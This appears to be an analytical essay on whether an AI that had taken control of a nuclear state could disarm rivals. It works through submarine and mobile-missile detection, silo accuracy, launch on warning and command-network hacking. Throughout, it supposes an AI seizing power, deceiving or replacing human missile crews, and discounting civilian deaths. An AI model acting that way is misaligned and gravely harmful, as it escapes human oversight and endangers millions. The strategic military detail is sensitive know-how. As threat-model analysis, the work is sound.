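Even after a war begins, the two sides may be able to limit it. Schelling observed that enemies often settle, without negotiating, on limits that both can recognise, such as a coastline or the line between conventional and nuclear weapons. In Goldstein's numerical example, each side gets a payoff of 0.4 if both fight a limited war and 0.1 if both fight a total one. If only one shows restraint, it gets nothing and the other gets 0.3. So each side should hold back only if it thinks the other is more than 50 per cent likely to do the same.

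Human adversaries find it easier to spare each other's civilians because both sides have civilians they want to protect. Goldstein argues that an AI might have no civilians, cities or territory of its own, so humans would have nothing to spare in exchange for the AI sparing people. This problem is smaller when the AI controls a great power, because the captured state has borders, ports and warheads, and the familiar limits on war still make sense. But the AI may still lack a reason to spare foreign cities in order to protect those of the state it controls.

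The model applies only to AI with roughly human-level power, since a vastly stronger AI would not need to bargain. An AI-controlled state might be far ahead in technology and still have to bargain if other states could destroy something it needed.

An AI might also adopt a policy of ignoring threats. If everyone knows that an agent will never give in, nobody gains by threatening it, which is why some governments refuse to pay ransoms. Rendall and colleagues mention that advanced AI might help states make binding commitments, which they could use for coercion as well as cooperation.

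But the policy works only if outside governments believe the AI will follow it, and they would have no easy way to check its intentions. They might also retaliate out of anger or duty, even if they knew it would change nothing, and the AI would still suffer all the damage. Outside states could also make commitments, such as the "dead hand" systems Goldstein and Salib describe, which might launch automatically unless someone sent a coded cancellation at regular intervals. If both sides committed never to back down, they could end up in a nuclear war that neither wanted.

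### Which human restraints would carry over

Other things besides fear of retaliation have stopped human leaders from using nuclear weapons. Of these, doubt about whether an attack would succeed is the most likely to restrain an AI too, since a capable AI might understand the limits of its own predictions better than a president would. But doubt only affects *q*, so an AI with a low enough *D* could attack even if it were very unsure of success.

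The taboo on nuclear use is partly moral and partly practical. An AI might not feel the moral revulsion. But as Goldstein points out, states also avoid using nuclear weapons because each expects the others to do the same, which makes restraint the best choice. A purely selfish AI could follow the taboo for that reason, but it would stop once it expected to gain more by breaking it, for example when it thought it could disarm everyone at once.

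Public opinion would matter only while the AI needed people to cooperate. Protests and strikes could slow it down if it ruled through elected officials and relied on human workers, but they would threaten it much less if it ruled openly with robots and automated police.

Slow institutions would do little to restrain an AI that already ran the ministries, but the AI would probably need human crews for some of its weapons at first. A missile officer might refuse an order that came from an AI, or one that made no sense, so the AI would have a reason to replace the crews or deceive them. Rendall and colleagues warn that an AI race would encourage states to automate decisions about nuclear weapons. If a state had done so before the AI took over, fewer people would be in a position to refuse its orders.

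## Finding and tracking missile submarines

An AI that cared little about the people it ruled might accept worse odds than a president would, but it would still need some chance of escaping retaliation. That chance depends heavily on finding the other state's missile submarines. Satellites can photograph silos, airfields and ports, but light and radio waves fade quickly in seawater. Sound travels much further, so navies mostly hunt submarines by listening, but the newest submarines are very quiet. According to the Hoover Institution study, the easiest way to track a submarine is to follow it from its home port, as the US Navy often did with Soviet boats. If nobody follows it out, the area where it could be hiding grows every hour.

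### How quickly a sighting goes out of date

Detecting a submarine means finding that it is at a particular place at a particular time. Tracking it means keeping a current estimate of its position. To carry out a disarming strike, an attacker must simultaneously track every missile submarine the target has at sea, or at least have detected each one very recently.

According to Pimpale, a one-megaton nuclear depth charge can destroy a modern submarine up to 2.25 miles (3.6 km) away, so each charge covers about 41 square km. The table assumes the submarine sails away at 10 km an hour in an unknown direction after the last contact, and ignores overlap between explosions.

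| Time since last contact | Area where the submarine could be | One-megaton weapons needed to cover it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 314 square km | 8 |
| 6 hours | 11,300 square km | 275 |
| 24 hours | 181,000 square km | 4,400 |

An attacker might reasonably use eight weapons to destroy a submarine that carries dozens of warheads. But a captured United States would have only 1,770 deployed warheads for all its targets, and its missile warheads all have yields well below a megaton. A system that spotted every submarine only once a day would therefore be almost useless for a strike, but hourly detection would be extremely dangerous.

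The attacker would at least know roughly how many submarines it had to find. Stefanick (2025), in *Undersea nuclear forces*, assumes that satellites can see any submarine in port or on the surface, so a boat missing from its berth is probably at sea. (It could also be under cover. China appears to have an underground submarine base.)

False alarms are a more serious problem. Suppose a network makes a million decisions an hour about whether a patch of sea contains a submarine, and wrongly reports one in 10,000. That gives 100 false contacts an hour, when perhaps ten submarines are really there. Operators can make the sensors less sensitive, but then they miss real submarines; otherwise, their software may string false contacts together into convincing tracks of submarines that don't exist. Stefanick cites theoretical work showing that above a certain density of false alarms, a tracking program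 can lose its targets even with unlimited computing power. Better AI could help keep the density below that threshold by producing fewer false alarms.

### How far away a submarine can be heard

Passive sonar only listens. Engineers describe its performance in decibels, a logarithmic scale on which 10 decibels means ten times the power and 6 decibels about four times. The calculation starts with the noise the submarine makes, then subtracts what is lost on the way and the background noise. It adds the benefit of using many hydrophones and good software, and subtracts the margin needed for a reliable detection:

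*SE* = *SL* − *TL* − *NL* + *G* − *DT*

*SE* is the signal excess, *SL* the source level, *TL* the transmission loss, *NL* the noise level, *G* the gain from the array and its processing, and *DT* the detection threshold. The sonar will probably detect the submarine if *SE* is above zero.

In the simplest case, called spherical spreading, sound spreads evenly in all directions and the loss is 20 log₁₀ *r*, where *r* is the distance in metres. With invented values of *SL* = 120, *NL* = 65, *G* = 20 and *DT* = 5, the sonar can tolerate a loss of 120 − 65 + 20 − 5 = 70 decibels, which corresponds to a range of 3.2 km. If AI adds 6 decibels of processing gain, the range doubles to 6.3 km and the area covered quadruples, from 31 to 125 square km. If the enemy then builds a submarine that is 6 decibels quieter, the range falls back to 3.2 km.

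Under ideal conditions, a navy could also gain 6 decibels by using four times as many hydrophones. But long arrays are awkward to tow, and sound waves become irregular as they travel, so at some point extra hydrophones stop helping.

Sea conditions can affect detection more than either side's engineering. Stefanick cites measurements near Hainan, where China bases missile submarines, showing that a small change of direction altered transmission loss by 20 to 30 decibels. Under spherical spreading, 20 decibels changes the detection range tenfold. In the Barents Sea, where Russian submarines patrol, shipping has been adding about 10 decibels of background noise per decade, enough to cut the range by about two thirds. *Climate Change and Military Power* (2024) finds that warming seas are likely to shorten detection ranges in most of the areas it examines.

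The resulting estimates vary widely, as in a 2021 Chinese naval study of the Miyako Strait, a passage about 250 km wide between the East China Sea and the Pacific. It estimates that an American listening array towed by a ship would detect a slow Chinese submarine at 1 to 6 km, and that a large American array on the seabed would do so at 5 to 63 km. The seabed array would detect a fast submarine at 50 to 90 km, which is why missile submarines move slowly on patrol.

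### Watching a whole ocean

A sensor with a range of 10 km covers about 314 square km. About 32,000 of them would have a combined coverage equal to 10 million square km, but circles that don't overlap leave gaps, so a navy would need about 38,500 to cover an area that size completely. A gain of 6 decibels would double each sensor's range and cut the 32,000 to 8,000. Cutting it to 320 would require ten times the range, or a gain of 20 decibels, which means detecting a signal a hundred times weaker.

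Following a submarine is harder still. Passive sonar gives the direction of a sound but not its distance, so the follower has to manoeuvre to work out where the target is, and it usually has to be faster than the target to do this. Underwater drones carry too little energy to do this easily. Chinese naval researchers calculated how far an American drone called Proteus could go with an improved power source. At 9.3 km an hour it would travel 2,780 km in about twelve and a half days, but at 19 km an hour it would run out of energy after 560 km, or about 30 hours. A submarine could therefore drain a drone's power by speeding up for a day or two, though it would make more noise. Even at the slower speed, following a 75-day patrol would take six drones in turn.

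Because no one would know in advance where one drone would have to take over from another, drones would have to be spread across the whole area. Stefanick assumes that they can signal to each other over 10 km, and so places one every 10 km across 10 million square km of ocean. That requires 100,000 drones on station and many more in transit or repair. The drones can be no farther apart than they can communicate without giving themselves away, and Stefanick thinks 10 km is generous, since a signal loud enough to carry that far could alert the submarine.

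AI might make such a fleet affordable. If each drone cost $2 million (an invented figure), 100,000 would cost $200 billion, and the tenfold saving that Pimpale forecasts would cut that to $20 billion. But AI would not make messages travel better through water. Diesel engines would extend the drones' range, but they are noisy. A small reactor would need so much quieting that the drone would approach the size and cost of an attack submarine.

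The Center for Maritime Strategy's *Unmanned Vessels Threaten to Undermine the Sea-Based Deterrent* is more pessimistic, treating drones that can track American missile submarines as a matter of "when". It points out that a small, slow drone is hard to hear, and that a missile submarine can't use active sonar to look for it without revealing its own position. This is a good argument about drones that wait in one place, but a weaker one about drones that have to keep up with a submarine for weeks.

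The defender can also attack the listening network. Fixed arrays need cables to shore, and in 2021 the cables of a Norwegian undersea surveillance network were cut. Russia has specialised equipment for disrupting such systems. A captured state could lay spare cables, but a sudden gap in coverage would leave every track in the area out of date within hours.

### Magnetic fields, wakes and lasers

Submarines are large steel objects that distort the Earth's magnetic field. Ordinary detectors pick up this distortion at roughly a kilometre or less. Pimpale mentions a superconducting detector, developed by China in 2017, that could supposedly find a submarine 6 km away. The signal falls with the cube of distance, so detecting a submarine at 6 km instead of 1 km takes a detector 216 times as sensitive. Each detector would cover only 113 square km, so covering 10 million square km would take about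 88,000 of them. Such a detector would also be easy to fool, because a decoy with 1/216 of the submarine's magnetic strength would look the same from 1 km as the submarine does from 6 km. Magnetic sensors are more useful for confirming a contact or guarding a narrow passage.

Pimpale is also somewhat optimistic about neutrinos, particles that a submarine's reactor emits and no shielding can stop. Small detectors have worked close to power-station reactors. But neutrinos spread out in all directions, so a detector 10 km from a reactor receives only 1/250,000 as many as one 20 metres away.

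Satellites are more important for the argument that AI could expose submarines, because they can search without a known starting point. Pimpale writes that a moving submarine can, in certain conditions, leave a wake on the surface that radar satellites can detect. American and Soviet scientists studied the idea intensively from the 1970s, and there is evidence that some of the effects are real. In a 2017 simulation, Liu and Jin found that radar could identify a submerged body's wake under suitable conditions, but that the chance fell sharply if the body was slow or deep, the wind was strong, or the radar was far away relative to its own speed.

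That last condition is a problem for satellites. Synthetic aperture radar, the type used here, relies on its own motion to build a sharp image, so anything else that moves appears in the wrong place. For a satellite 600 km away and travelling at 7.5 km a second, water moving towards it at 1 metre a second appears 80 metres from its true position. The motion of ordinary waves therefore blurs the faint pattern of a wake. The other conditions are normal on patrol, since missile submarines spend most of their time slow and deep. A large constellation of satellites could watch the sea surface almost continuously, but Stefanick finds no evidence that it could reliably detect submarines on patrol without too many false alarms. Secret research might have made more progress.

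Laser detection doesn't depend on a submarine's speed. A satellite sends a pulse of light into the sea and looks for an early reflection from the hull. Pimpale says this works for submarines within 200 metres of the surface, and the longer essay mentions Chinese work towards 500 metres. But very little light would return from these depths. If light loses 3 per cent of its strength with every metre, a reasonable figure for clear ocean water, about 5 per cent remains after a return trip to a depth of 50 metres. From 200 metres, about five parts in a million remain, and the light from 500 metres is roughly 90 million times weaker still. Coastal water is much murkier. The Chinese scientists who designed Guanlan, an ocean-research satellite mission, wrote of a "transparent ocean" only down to about the thermocline, the layer where the water turns sharply colder.

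Power is another constraint. In Stefanick's calculation, the satellite needs three pulses to land on a hull 10 metres across while moving at 7 km a second, which means about 2,000 pulses a second. At one joule each, the laser uses 2 kilowatts. That sounds modest, but it examines only a single line beneath the satellite. To sweep a strip 10 km wide with lines 10 metres apart, it would need about 2 megawatts, far more than the International Space Station's solar panels produce. (Pulses of around 5 joules could also injure people's eyes, which might not stop a misaligned AI.)

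Clouds also block lasers. Pimpale replies that an attacker can wait for good weather. If eight American submarines are in different parts of the ocean, and each is under a clear sky half the time, all eight will be under clear skies on about one day in 256. They would also all have to be shallow enough for the lasers to reach on that day. Waiting would work much better against a state with only one submarine at sea.

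### Combining weak signals

Pimpale accepts that none of these methods would be decisive but hopes that AI could combine them. Suppose five sensors scan the same 32,000 patches of sea. Each detects 30 per cent of the submarines present and raises a false alarm over 1 per cent of empty patches, which is about 320 false alarms per sensor. If the system requires at least two sensors to agree, it detects 47 per cent of the submarines and raises only about 31 false alarms.

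This calculation assumes that the sensors fail independently, but a submarine that goes deeper weakens its wake, heat trail and laser reflection at the same time. Combining the sensors' raw data before deciding what counts as a contact works better for faint signals, but it requires the sensors to send far more data, which is hard to send through water.

Sanchez expects only gradual gains from AI in passive sonar, which is close to Stefanick's view. Stefanick reports that neural networks detect submarines best when combined with knowledge of ocean physics, and that they still perform worse when the signal is weak. A navy listening in its own waters has years of recordings from the same places and knows which contacts were real, so it can train better models than an intruder can.

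### The search in defended waters

Stefanick, who has worked on undersea warfare since 1985, expects submarines to remain reliable second-strike forces for at least 20 years. In the central example, ten American attack submarines search for five missile submarines in 3 million square km, roughly the area where either Russia's or China's boats patrol. Each attack submarine moves at 10 km an hour and detects everything within 10 km, so it sweeps 200 square km an hour. Together, the ten would cover the area in 63 days.

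That would be enough if the targets stayed still. When they move, they can wander into water that the hunters have already searched. The chance of having found a given submarine after *t* days is then

*P* = 1 − e^(−*t*/63)

After 60 days, the chance of having found all five submarines is about 10 per cent. After about 180 days, the chance of having found any given submarine reaches 95 per cent, but the chance of having found all five is still only 77 per cent.

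These assumptions help the hunters, who get no false alarms, meet no resistance and know which region each target is in. But Stefanick commits only ten attack submarines to each area because a navy at war needs the rest elsewhere. An AI might choose differently. If it sent all 50 American attack submarines, split evenly between Russian and Chinese waters, and needed none of them for anything else, reaching 95 per cent for each target would take about 75 days. Another 6 decibels of processing gain would cut this to about 38. (Doubling the range only doubles the rate of a moving search, because the submarine sweeps a strip that is twice as wide.)

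Russia and China keep their missile submarines in "bastions", home waters guarded by aircraft, ships, mines and seabed sensors, so a hunter risks being detected while it searches. If the defender is three times as likely as the hunter to make a detection in any given hour, the defender will make the first one 75 per cent of the time. A missile submarine can also lead a follower past friendly sensors, a tactic American analysts called "delousing". Clark and Walton (2023), in *Fighting into the Bastions*, warn that such defences are already eroding American submarines' ability to reach their targets. They want the US Navy to use more decoys, jamming and drones.

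Decoys are fairly easy to make, because a loudspeaker can play a recording of a real submarine. At long range in shallow water, the details that would give away the recording tend to disappear. Russia's Rubin design bureau advertises a drone called Surrogat that can travel 1,400 km and imitate a submarine, though no one outside Russia has confirmed how well it works. Each decoy takes up the hunter's time, and the longer the hunter stays in the bastion, the more chances the defender has to find it.

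Stefanick's conclusion assumes that sensors and software will improve at about the same pace on both sides, so that a defender can put new technology into its own waters before an attacker can spread it across an ocean. That might not hold against a captured state. Pimpale objects that AI could put one side years ahead. Stefanick also expects rivals to notice a large surveillance network in time to respond, though they might miss better software. If a large AI lead made both assumptions false, the geographical advantages would remain, but the defender might not know that it needed decoys until it was too late.

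### The case for a transparent ocean

The strongest opposing study, *Transparent Oceans?* (Bradbury, Bainbridge and colleagues, Australian National University, 2020), concludes that the oceans are likely, and from some perspectives very likely, to become transparent by the 2050s. It argues that better ways of hiding would only reduce the chance of detection from "very likely" to "likely". Geography would also matter less, so the West would lose some of the advantage it gets from narrow passages such as those around China.

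They reached this result by structured expert judgement. Participants in a 2019 workshop identified the questions, such as whether underwater communication would improve enough to support a dense network of sensors. Each question started at even odds. The team then judged how strongly progress on one would promote progress on another, with "likely" standing for about 75 per cent. A program called Intelfuze combined the judgements.

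The program makes the reasoning consistent, but it cannot make the judgements correct. The result also depends heavily on the model's structure. If three independent advances are each 75 per cent likely, the chance that the ocean becomes transparent is 42 per cent if all three are needed and 98 per cent if any one is enough. The study treats advances as influences on one another, which falls somewhere between these two cases.

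Bradbury and colleagues also define a transparent ocean as one in which sensors can detect large objects such as submarines. An attacker would need more than that, because detection may not provide continuous tracks of a whole fleet. They therefore disagree with Stefanick less than it seems, especially since their study looks much further ahead. More generally, they rightly point out that nobody predicted lasers or gene editing decades in advance. If AI compressed 25 years of research into five, their forecast for the 2050s could become relevant in the 2030s.

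A September 2025 article from City St George's, University of London, already predicts that in the 2030s the oceans will become as transparent to sensors as the skies became to radar. The prediction relies on AI to coordinate many sonar transmitters and receivers on ships, aircraft and uncrewed vessels. This active sonar sends out pulses of sound and detects the echoes, so it can find even a silent submarine. Pimpale puts the range of low-frequency systems at about 50 to 100 km. At those ranges, between 320 and 1,270 of them could cover 10 million square km, an area that would take 32,000 passive sensors with a range of 10 km. A great power with large shipyards could plausibly build enough of the active systems.

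Active sonar is therefore probably the most promising route for an attacker with a lot of industry, but it is impossible to hide. A submarine can hear the pulses from much further away than the sonar can detect the submarine, and it can use absorbent coatings or steer through a gap in coverage. Other governments would also see hundreds of ships using sonar in their submarines' patrol areas, and could jam or sink them. An AI that built such a fleet would have to survive the resulting crisis before it could use the tracking data.

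### Programmes in 2025 and 2026

China is the most active builder of undersea sensors. Horowitz (2026), in *China's Undersea Strategy*, told a US congressional commission that China's undersea expansion is arguably the most consequential since the Cold War. At the Joint Sea-2025 exercise near Vladivostok in August 2025, Chinese and Russian forces linked their communications and shared tracks and ocean data in real time. Defense One's *China's burgeoning undersea sensor net aims to turn the ocean transparent* describes this as an early demonstration of a five-layer network that China plans to extend across several seas. The exercise is evidence that two navies can share data quickly, but it provides little evidence about whether they could find an American missile submarine in the deep Pacific.

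Asia Times reports that Chinese articles, possibly published with state approval, claim such a network could cut an enemy submarine's chance of survival to 5 per cent. Edward Black and Sidharth Kaushal, writing for the Royal United Services Institute, caution that this would take several layers of linked sensors and presumably a lot of data on how the target sounds. Even if the 5 per cent figure is right, there would be about a 40 per cent chance that at least one of ten submarines survived, if the hunts were independent.

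The United States is planning radar satellites that could watch moving targets continuously, and Pimpale says the first is due to launch in 2028. These satellites would probably threaten mobile launchers sooner than submarines. Pimpale agrees that no country can find all of another's submarines today, but thinks a state with strong enough AI could make submarines visible within two to four years.

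### How the fleets differ

| Fleet | Missile submarines | Where they hide | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 14 | Open Atlantic and Pacific, tens of millions of square km | Few escorts if an enemy learned to find them |
| Russia | 13 | Barents, Kara and Okhotsk seas, about 3 million square km | Northern bases close to NATO territory |
| China | 6 | South China, East China and Yellow seas, about 3 million square km | Noisier boats and much shallow water |
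| France | 4 | Open ocean | Often only one at sea |
| Britain | 4 | Open ocean | Often only one at sea |

American submarines are probably the quietest and have the most room to hide. An AI that controlled China would have to search an area about ten times as large as a bastion, so with the same number of hunters the search would take about five years instead of Stefanick's 180 days. The AI would almost certainly need a new kind of sensor.

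An AI that controlled the United States would know roughly where to look for Russian and Chinese submarines and would have the best attack submarines, but its forces would have to fight their way into those waters. Russia's newer Borei class may be almost as quiet as American boats. China's submarines are noisier, though a retired US naval intelligence officer told Congress in 2018 that they were not loud enough to be found with high certainty once a crisis began. Much of the water Chinese submarines use is shallow. The Yellow Sea is at most 140 metres deep, which keeps submarines near the surface, where their wakes are stronger. But shallow water also makes passive sonar unreliable, favours defensive mines, and would expose American attack submarines to Chinese radar aircraft.

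Britain and France have quiet submarines and access to deep water. In 2009 HMS *Vanguard* and the French *Le Triomphant* collided in the Atlantic, apparently because neither had detected the other. But with only one boat at sea, either country would lose its whole force if an attacker found and destroyed that boat. An attacker that could wait for one lucky detection would have a far better chance than if it had to find eight submarines at once. A captured United States might also have good recordings of British submarines after decades of working with the Royal Navy. Britain and France could make the search much harder by each sending a second boat to sea in a crisis, provided they saw the crisis coming and had one ready to sail.

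## Finding mobile missiles, destroying silos and disabling command networks

An attacker that found every missile submarine would still face the weapons on land. Russia, China and several smaller nuclear states carry some of their missiles on mobile launchers, while the United States, Britain and France have none. Finding mobile launchers therefore matters most if the AI controls the United States. Missiles in silos are in fixed locations but can be launched within minutes. If the attacker could not destroy all these weapons in time, it might still try to block the order to fire them.

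### How far a launcher can drive

A launcher that drives off just after a satellite photographs it could be anywhere in a circle whose radius is its speed multiplied by the time since the photograph. The circle's area is π(*vt*)², so doubling either the speed or the delay quadruples it. The table assumes a speed of 60 km an hour and open ground in every direction.

| Time since last sighting | Radius | Area where the launcher could be |
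|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 10 km | 314 square km |
| 30 minutes | 30 km | 2,830 square km |
| 1.5 hours | 90 km | 25,400 square km |
| 4 hours | 240 km | 181,000 square km |

The delay lasts until a weapon arrives. If analysts take an hour to spot the launcher in the image and the missile flies for 30 minutes, the attacker has to cover 25,400 square km. An AI that spotted the launcher in one minute would cut this to about 3,000 square km. Even instant detection would leave 2,830 square km, because the missile would still take 30 minutes to arrive.

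A real launcher has fewer places to go because it mostly keeps to roads. Fetter and Sankaran (2024), in *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability*, estimate that an attacker would need up to a dozen warheads to destroy a launcher confined to one road, and at least several dozen for one that can choose between roads or leave them. Destroying 100 launchers would therefore take 1,200 warheads at a dozen each, or 3,600 at three dozen each. A captured United States would have 3,700 usable warheads, of which 1,770 are deployed.

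It could avoid using most of these warheads by sending its missiles new coordinates in flight. According to Fetter and Sankaran, the United States has never equipped its nuclear missiles to receive them, for fear that an enemy might interfere with the signal or divert the warhead. Ballistic warheads also cannot steer once they separate from the missile, about ten minutes after launch. An AI might accept the risk of interference, but it would first have to build and deploy a new generation of missiles.

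### What satellites can see

Satellites with ordinary cameras need daylight and fairly clear skies, which they get over land about 30 per cent of the time. Fetter and Sankaran checked the 2021 weather at four American submarine and bomber bases and found that all four were visible at once for only 64 of the year's 8,760 hours. The company Planet has 21 camera satellites, and one passes over a given place about every four hours. It plans to increase this to 30 passes a day, which would cut the gap between passes to 48 minutes and the area a launcher could reach in that time to about 7,200 square km. Clouds would still block the view on many passes.

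Radar works at night and through cloud. One mode images the ground, and another detects moving vehicles by the change in frequency of their echoes. The second mode cannot detect a launcher once it parks, so the system has to find it again among other parked vehicles. In 2007 the US Congressional Budget Office studied a constellation of 21 large radar satellites. Even on the most optimistic assumptions, the constellation could have observed fairly fast vehicles in a given area only 40 to 67 per cent of the time.

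The most detailed work on whether more satellites would solve the problem is *Hide and Seek*, a 2021 doctoral thesis by Thomas MacDonald, a nuclear engineer. MacDonald designed sets of radar satellites and ran repeated random simulations to estimate how often they would detect launchers. Two further models estimated how uncertain the searcher would be about each launcher's position and how many explosions would cover the uncertain area. MacDonald applied these models to attacks on an equal opponent and on a weaker one. Tracking required 50 or more satellites, depending on the conditions, at a total cost of a few hundred billion dollars.

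A great power could afford that even without cheaper engineering. MacDonald nevertheless concludes that such satellites are unlikely to threaten mobile missiles seriously, because the defender has countermeasures that are cheap or already available. Lalwani described several of them to 80,000 Hours:

- Netting over a stretch of road hides a launcher from the moment it drives underneath, so the searcher no longer knows whether it has stopped, turned round or left by another exit.
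- Decoys give the attacker more vehicles to follow and destroy. If each of 100 launchers had nine convincing decoys, the 1,200 warheads in the single-road case would become 12,000.
- Short, irregular moves at night or under cloud give cameras few chances to see a launcher.
- Anti-satellite weapons could open a gap in coverage, during which many launchers could move at once.

Attacking satellites is the riskiest of these, because the captured state might treat it as the start of a war. It also helps only if the launchers have somewhere to hide before coverage returns.

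In an earlier Chinese analysis, *Tracking Chinese Strategic Mobile Missiles*, Li (2007) also doubted that a planned American radar system could keep track of China's DF-31 missiles, but concluded that their survival was not guaranteed because the American arsenal was so large. An attacker with enough warheads can make up for poor information about the missiles' locations by striking a larger area. The number of warheads the captured state has therefore matters as much as its sensors.

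### Good crews and careless ones

*Tracking Mobile Missiles from Space* (MacDonald, 2023) argues that earlier writers greatly underestimated how hard mobile launchers are to track, because they implicitly assumed that crews would operate them badly. Launchers can easily survive today if crews make simple changes in how they operate them, and better equipment could protect them into the near future.

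Mobile launchers may be difficult to operate well, however. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Nuclear Stability and the Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2016) points out that a launcher rarely travels alone. It needs guards with their own vehicles, and most countries keep the warhead and its crew separate from the missile for safety. All these people have to communicate, and an opponent can intercept their messages or watch the convoy through drones, hacked security cameras and mobile phones. MacDonald's thesis covers only space-based radar, so it doesn't test what an AI could do by combining radar with thousands of roadside cameras. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2020) argues that new technology is making the United States and others better able to attack mobile nuclear forces.

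Practice would help the crews, but it would also show a watching AI how they behave. If the crews saved their best tricks for a war, the AI would have no examples of them to learn from, but the crews would be trying them for the first time.

These countermeasures also assume that the launchers have left their bases, but in peacetime many sit in garages at known locations. Fetter and Sankaran warn that satellites able to spot preparations for departure could tempt an attacker to strike before the launchers scatter, even if the attacker could not track them afterwards. An outside state that knew about the AI could keep some launchers permanently on the move with their warheads fitted. This would increase the risk of accidents and theft, and it would be a large change for China, which stores most of its warheads separately from its missiles.

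### Telling a launcher from a truck

Any search for mobile launchers would have to sort them from ordinary traffic. Fetter and Sankaran calculate that software which mistook 0.01 per cent of other vehicles for launchers could produce about 100 false targets for every real one. That ratio implies about a million other vehicles per launcher. An AI with a hundredth of that error rate would still produce about one false target for each real one, doubling the number of warheads needed.

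A defender can make mobile missiles harder to find by disguising their launchers as common vehicles. In the 1980s the Soviet Union worked on an intercontinental missile and launcher that would look like the hundreds of thousands of ordinary articulated lorries on Soviet roads. Even perfect photographs would not have shown which lorries carried missiles.

Image-recognition software can also fail without warning. The US Air Force trained an experimental program to recognise a missile from a slanted angle, then tested it on several missiles seen from almost directly above. It was right about 25 per cent of the time, though its confidence score was 90 per cent. Tiny, deliberate changes to an image can also make a program misclassify it. Other programs often misclassify the same altered image, so a defender may be able to cause errors in the attacker's software without having a copy of it.

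The Air Force result dates from 2021, and AI has improved greatly since then, so a captured state's software would probably make far fewer simple mistakes. But it would still have little data on how a rival behaves in the first hour of a nuclear war. In the 1991 Gulf War, Iraqi missiles broke up by accident as they fell, and the debris confused the American Patriot defence system, which needed eleven software changes before it worked against them. A state attempting a disarming strike would not have time to correct its software repeatedly.

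### Accurate warheads against silos

Missiles in silos rely on thick concrete and a quick launch to survive an attack, but the concrete now protects them much less than it once did. *The New Era of Counterforce* (Lieber and Press, 2017) argues that technological advances are making it harder for states to hide and protect their nuclear weapons. *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, a short version of the argument from International Security, puts the chance that one warhead from an American submarine would destroy a hardened silo at about 9 per cent in 1985 and about 90 per cent today. Most of the change comes from better guidance, because only a very close explosion can destroy a hardened silo.

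If each warhead succeeds or fails independently, an attacker in 1985 would have needed 49 of these warheads for a 99 per cent chance of destroying one silo. Today it would need two. Destroying every one of a large number of silos is still difficult. With two warheads for each of 200 silos, the attacker should expect about two silos to survive and has only a 13 per cent chance of destroying them all. A third warhead for each silo raises that chance to 82 per cent. As with the submarine hunts, the results might not be independent, since one shared guidance fault could leave dozens of silos intact.

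Lieber and Press apply their argument to all the ways of protecting nuclear weapons, but the evidence is much stronger for silos than for submarines. Snyder and Pelopidas (2019) object in *New Era or New Error?* that the original article gives no technically valid basis for thinking American missile submarines are becoming vulnerable, but this objection does not affect the silo figures.

Accuracy also lets an attacker use smaller warheads. In an earlier calculation, Lieber and Press estimated that the United States could have a more than 95 per cent chance of destroying all of China's silo-based intercontinental missiles while killing fewer than 700 people. China then had about 20 such silos, so this is roughly 35 deaths per silo. It has since built hundreds more. At the same rate, an attack on 300 silos would kill about 10,500 people, close to the tens of thousands Pimpale expects from a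 modern low-yield strike.

These estimates cover only part of a disarming strike. Firing dozens of warheads across the countryside to destroy each mobile launcher would kill far more people, and so would attacks on ports, airfields and command posts near cities. The estimates also assume no retaliation, but one surviving warhead that hit a large city could kill more people than the whole attack on the silos.

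Even an AI that did not care about these deaths might find a low estimate useful, because it would make any human officers the AI still needed more willing to believe they were ending a danger rather than starting a massacre.

### Launch on warning

This accuracy doesn't help an attacker if the missile has already launched. According to Pimpale, silos have the fastest reaction time of any nuclear launch platform, and their communications are the hardest to disrupt. A state that launches on warning can therefore fire its silo-based missiles, the most vulnerable part of its force, before the attack reaches them.

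Under current American policy, satellites must detect the launch of the attacking missiles and ground radars must then detect the warheads before the president can order the silo missiles to fire. Fetter and Sankaran estimate that the president must decide at least nine minutes before the first warhead lands. In the case they examined, this leaves 14 minutes to decide after the radars confirm an attack by ordinary ballistic missiles, but only two if the attack uses hypersonic glide vehicles. Glide vehicles spend most of their flight in the upper atmosphere, so they stay below the radars' view for longer. The United States could respond by dropping the radar requirement and relying on two different kinds of satellite.

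An attacker cannot know what Russia's president would do with those minutes. If it thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that Russia would launch in time, it cannot put its own chance of destroying the silo force above 70 per cent, however accurate its warheads are. Missiles fired from nearby submarines would shorten the warning, but they would have to reach every silo at almost the same time, because the first explosion would confirm that the attack was real and Russia could still launch from the remaining silos.

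Launch on warning is dangerous for everyone because a leader with only minutes to decide may act on a false alarm, and a missile cannot be called back. It also does not protect China's stored warheads or a submarine in port. It is most useful for keeping the attacker uncertain, and a government can get some of that benefit by never saying clearly whether it would launch on warning.

### Cutting the link between leaders and weapons

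An attacker that could keep the launch order from reaching the crews would not have to destroy the silos before their missiles launched. The American command network consists of more than 150 separate systems, including warning satellites, radars, command centres and several kinds of radio link. Its designers expected an enemy to attack it, so they provided more than one way to perform most functions.

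Some command bunkers lie about 700 metres underground, deep enough to survive a direct hit from a large nuclear weapon, so locating one more precisely doesn't help an attacker. The cables and antennas that connect it to the surface are more likely to be its weak point. Aircraft that serve as command posts survive by moving, and the curvature of the Earth hides them from distant ground radars. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that AI might help an attacker track command aircraft and vehicles, but considers the deep bunkers fairly immune.

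Large groups of small satellites could make communications still harder to cut. Fetter and Sankaran note that with 30,000 satellites in low orbit, about two dozen would be well above the horizon from any point on Earth. Shooting down a few would achieve little. But the satellites and their ground terminals would share much of their software, so a single flaw might affect thousands of them. An American company owns the largest of these networks, so no other state could rely on it if the AI controlled the United States.

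Russia attempted something like this just before its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Hackers disabled modems for the Viasat satellite network, which Ukrainian forces used, but Ukraine kept control of its forces and fought back effectively. More than a hundred cyberattacks on satellite systems followed during the war, and none was as sophisticated. Fetter and Sankaran think such attacks may work only once, and best when nobody expects them.

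### What AI-driven hacking could change

Nuclear command systems have flaws. In the 1990s the US Defense Department discovered an electronic back door that could have let an intruder send launch orders to its missile submarines. Investigators later found serious weaknesses in newer American weapons, including the Columbia-class submarine. Nobody outside the other nuclear states knows how many similar flaws their systems contain.

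AI has made software flaws much easier to find. Pimpale cites Anthropic's Mythos model as a 2026 demonstration that AI could discover them. Pimpale still thinks an attacker is unlikely to be able to hack a launch-on-warning system outright, but might confuse or delay it, or make its operators trust it less. If a warning network produced several false alarms in a month, for instance, commanders might hesitate when the real attack came. They might also fire in response to a false alarm, bringing on the nuclear strike the attacker wanted to avoid.

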